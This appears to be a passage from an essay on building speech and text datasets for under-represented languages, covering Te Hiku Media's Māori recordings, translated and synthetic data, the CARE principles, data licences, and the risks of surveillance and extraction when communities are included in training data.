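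Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, began its speech dataset with its own archive. The Spinoff's *reclaiming the future* reports that the archive held about 1,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 years. Te Hiku also needed younger speakers and learners as well as elders, so it asked the public to read phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people recorded over 300 hours in ten days, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that the resulting speech recogniser is 92 per cent accurate. This figure is hard to compare with WAXAL's because clear recordings of people reading are much easier to transcribe than spontaneous speech.

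Producing speech can take much less data than recognising it. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that was built from under eight hours of good recordings and had a word error rate of 6.78 per cent.

Projects that cover more languages tend to have less data for each one. FLEURS has about 12 hours of speech for each of 102 languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, came with funding for local groups, some of it for new datasets in 11 African languages.

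### Translated and machine-made text

The company Cohere's research lab released Aya in 2024. About 3,000 volunteers wrote and edited some 204,000 example questions and answers in 65 languages. The project's larger collection has 513 million examples, most of them machine-translated or reformatted from older datasets, which takes much less human work than writing new ones.

Translation brings the source text's culture into a dataset, so its direction matters. Translating a Yoruba page about akara into English adds Nigerian knowledge to an English dataset. Pouget and colleagues benefited in this way when they translated image captions from around the world into English, because the images kept their geographic diversity. Translating American recipes into Yoruba, however, teaches a model the Yoruba for "maple syrup". The result may be fluent, and it would raise the count of Yoruba pages, but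 it still describes American food. Swivuriso's language teams avoided this problem by writing the questions that prompted unscripted speech directly in each language.

Synthetic text, which is generated by a model, has a similar weakness. A model trained on little text about akara can produce a thousand recipes that all contain the same mistake. Synthetic text can also pass on opinions. In Liu and colleagues' work, student models learned their teacher models' political lean from answers to unrelated questions. Both kinds of data are still useful for skills that don't depend on culture, such as grammar or arithmetic, especially if speakers of the language check a sample.

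Machine-made labels need the same caution. Speech recognisers produced the published transcripts for 423 hours of the Bambara recordings, and people corrected 98 hours of transcripts to train the better recogniser. A new recogniser trained on the uncorrected transcripts could learn the errors in them.

### Who decides how others may use the data

Open-data rules usually aim to make data easy to find and reuse. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 because ease of reuse says nothing about who benefits. The letters stand for:

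- Collective benefit: the people whom the data concern should gain from them.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves.
- Responsibility: those who use the data should show how this supports the people concerned.
- Ethics: people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

The CARE principles call for more than individual consent. Shedlock told The Spinoff that individual ownership of data is "a very Pākehā" (European New Zealander) idea, because many people in a family or tribe hold the same knowledge. On this view, FHIBE's careful consent forms may cover a person's photograph, but they would not be enough for a community's story, which no one person can sign away.

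Te Hiku applies the idea through a licence named after kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. The licence lets contributors keep ownership and prohibits using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Waatea News (2025) reports that a University of Auckland project to coach learners' pronunciation works under this licence. Another arrangement involving Te Hiku, described in a release published by RNZ, forbids reuse of the recordings beyond what the parties have agreed.

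WAXAL's African partners also kept full ownership of the data, but they and Google released it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, for profit or not, as long as they credit the source. Their ownership therefore gives them little control over its use. Swivuriso has the same kind of licence, along with guidance on responsible use. A smaller South African dataset, with nine hours of speech, is under the Esethu licence, which focuses on community ownership and fair commercial use.

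If a restrictive licence prevents large developers from using Māori recordings, their assistants may stay poor at Māori, and the community has to build its own or negotiate. An open licence brings in more developers, but the community can no longer refuse one. Licence information is also easily lost as data is collected and reused to train models. Noh (2026), in *The Data We Don't See*, cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70 per cent lacked essential information about attribution.

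Noh proposes that other countries follow South Korea's approach to cultural data, which rests partly on its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. Noh argues that archives, training data and artists' rights are infrastructure, and that a country without rules for them lets foreign platforms decide how its culture circulates. South Korea's music and television give it unusual bargaining power, so Mali could hardly copy the approach unchanged. National control also differs from community control, because a ministry can negotiate well with foreign companies and still overlook a minority at home.

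### The case against being included

Some critics argue that people can be better off missing from a dataset. A face recogniser that works well on darker-skinned women also makes them easier for the police to track. Xiang and colleagues mention this worry about the "hypervisibility" of marginalised groups. Voice recordings carry a similar risk, and Diack and colleagues accept that accent and language can reveal a speaker's background even without a name.

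Being left out of the training data is poor protection, though, because the police may use the system anyway and arrest the wrong person. Collecting only enough data for a test, as FHIBE does, exposes fewer people, and a licence like Te Hiku's can forbid surveillance, at least for users who obey it. But where the use itself is harmful, refusing or banning the system makes more sense than improving the data. The objection to collecting more data is much weaker when the aim is something like a better recipe for akara.

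Another objection, also made in the colonial argument, is that collecting data can be extractive. WAXAL partly addresses this because African institutions led the collection, local experts earned well above the average hourly wage, and anyone in Africa can build on the result. But Google can also build on it, with far more computing power, and the licence doesn't require it to share any profit. Te Hiku's terms address that problem more directly, but they depend on an organisation with its own archive and engineers.

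A perfectly proportional dataset can still reproduce inequality. If a collection of photographs matched the world's population exactly, a larger share of people would be in villages in the African photographs than in the European ones, because a larger share of Africans live in villages. A model trained on the collection could then learn to guess "village" from a face. Xiang and colleagues found a similar tendency in CLIP, which predicted rural scenes more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

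Curators can argue that a dataset doesn't need to match the proportions of the population. They can include more pictures of office workers in Nairobi than the population would justify, so that a person's face is less predictive of the setting. Someone has to choose the target mix, and recording that choice in a datasheet at least lets others dispute it.
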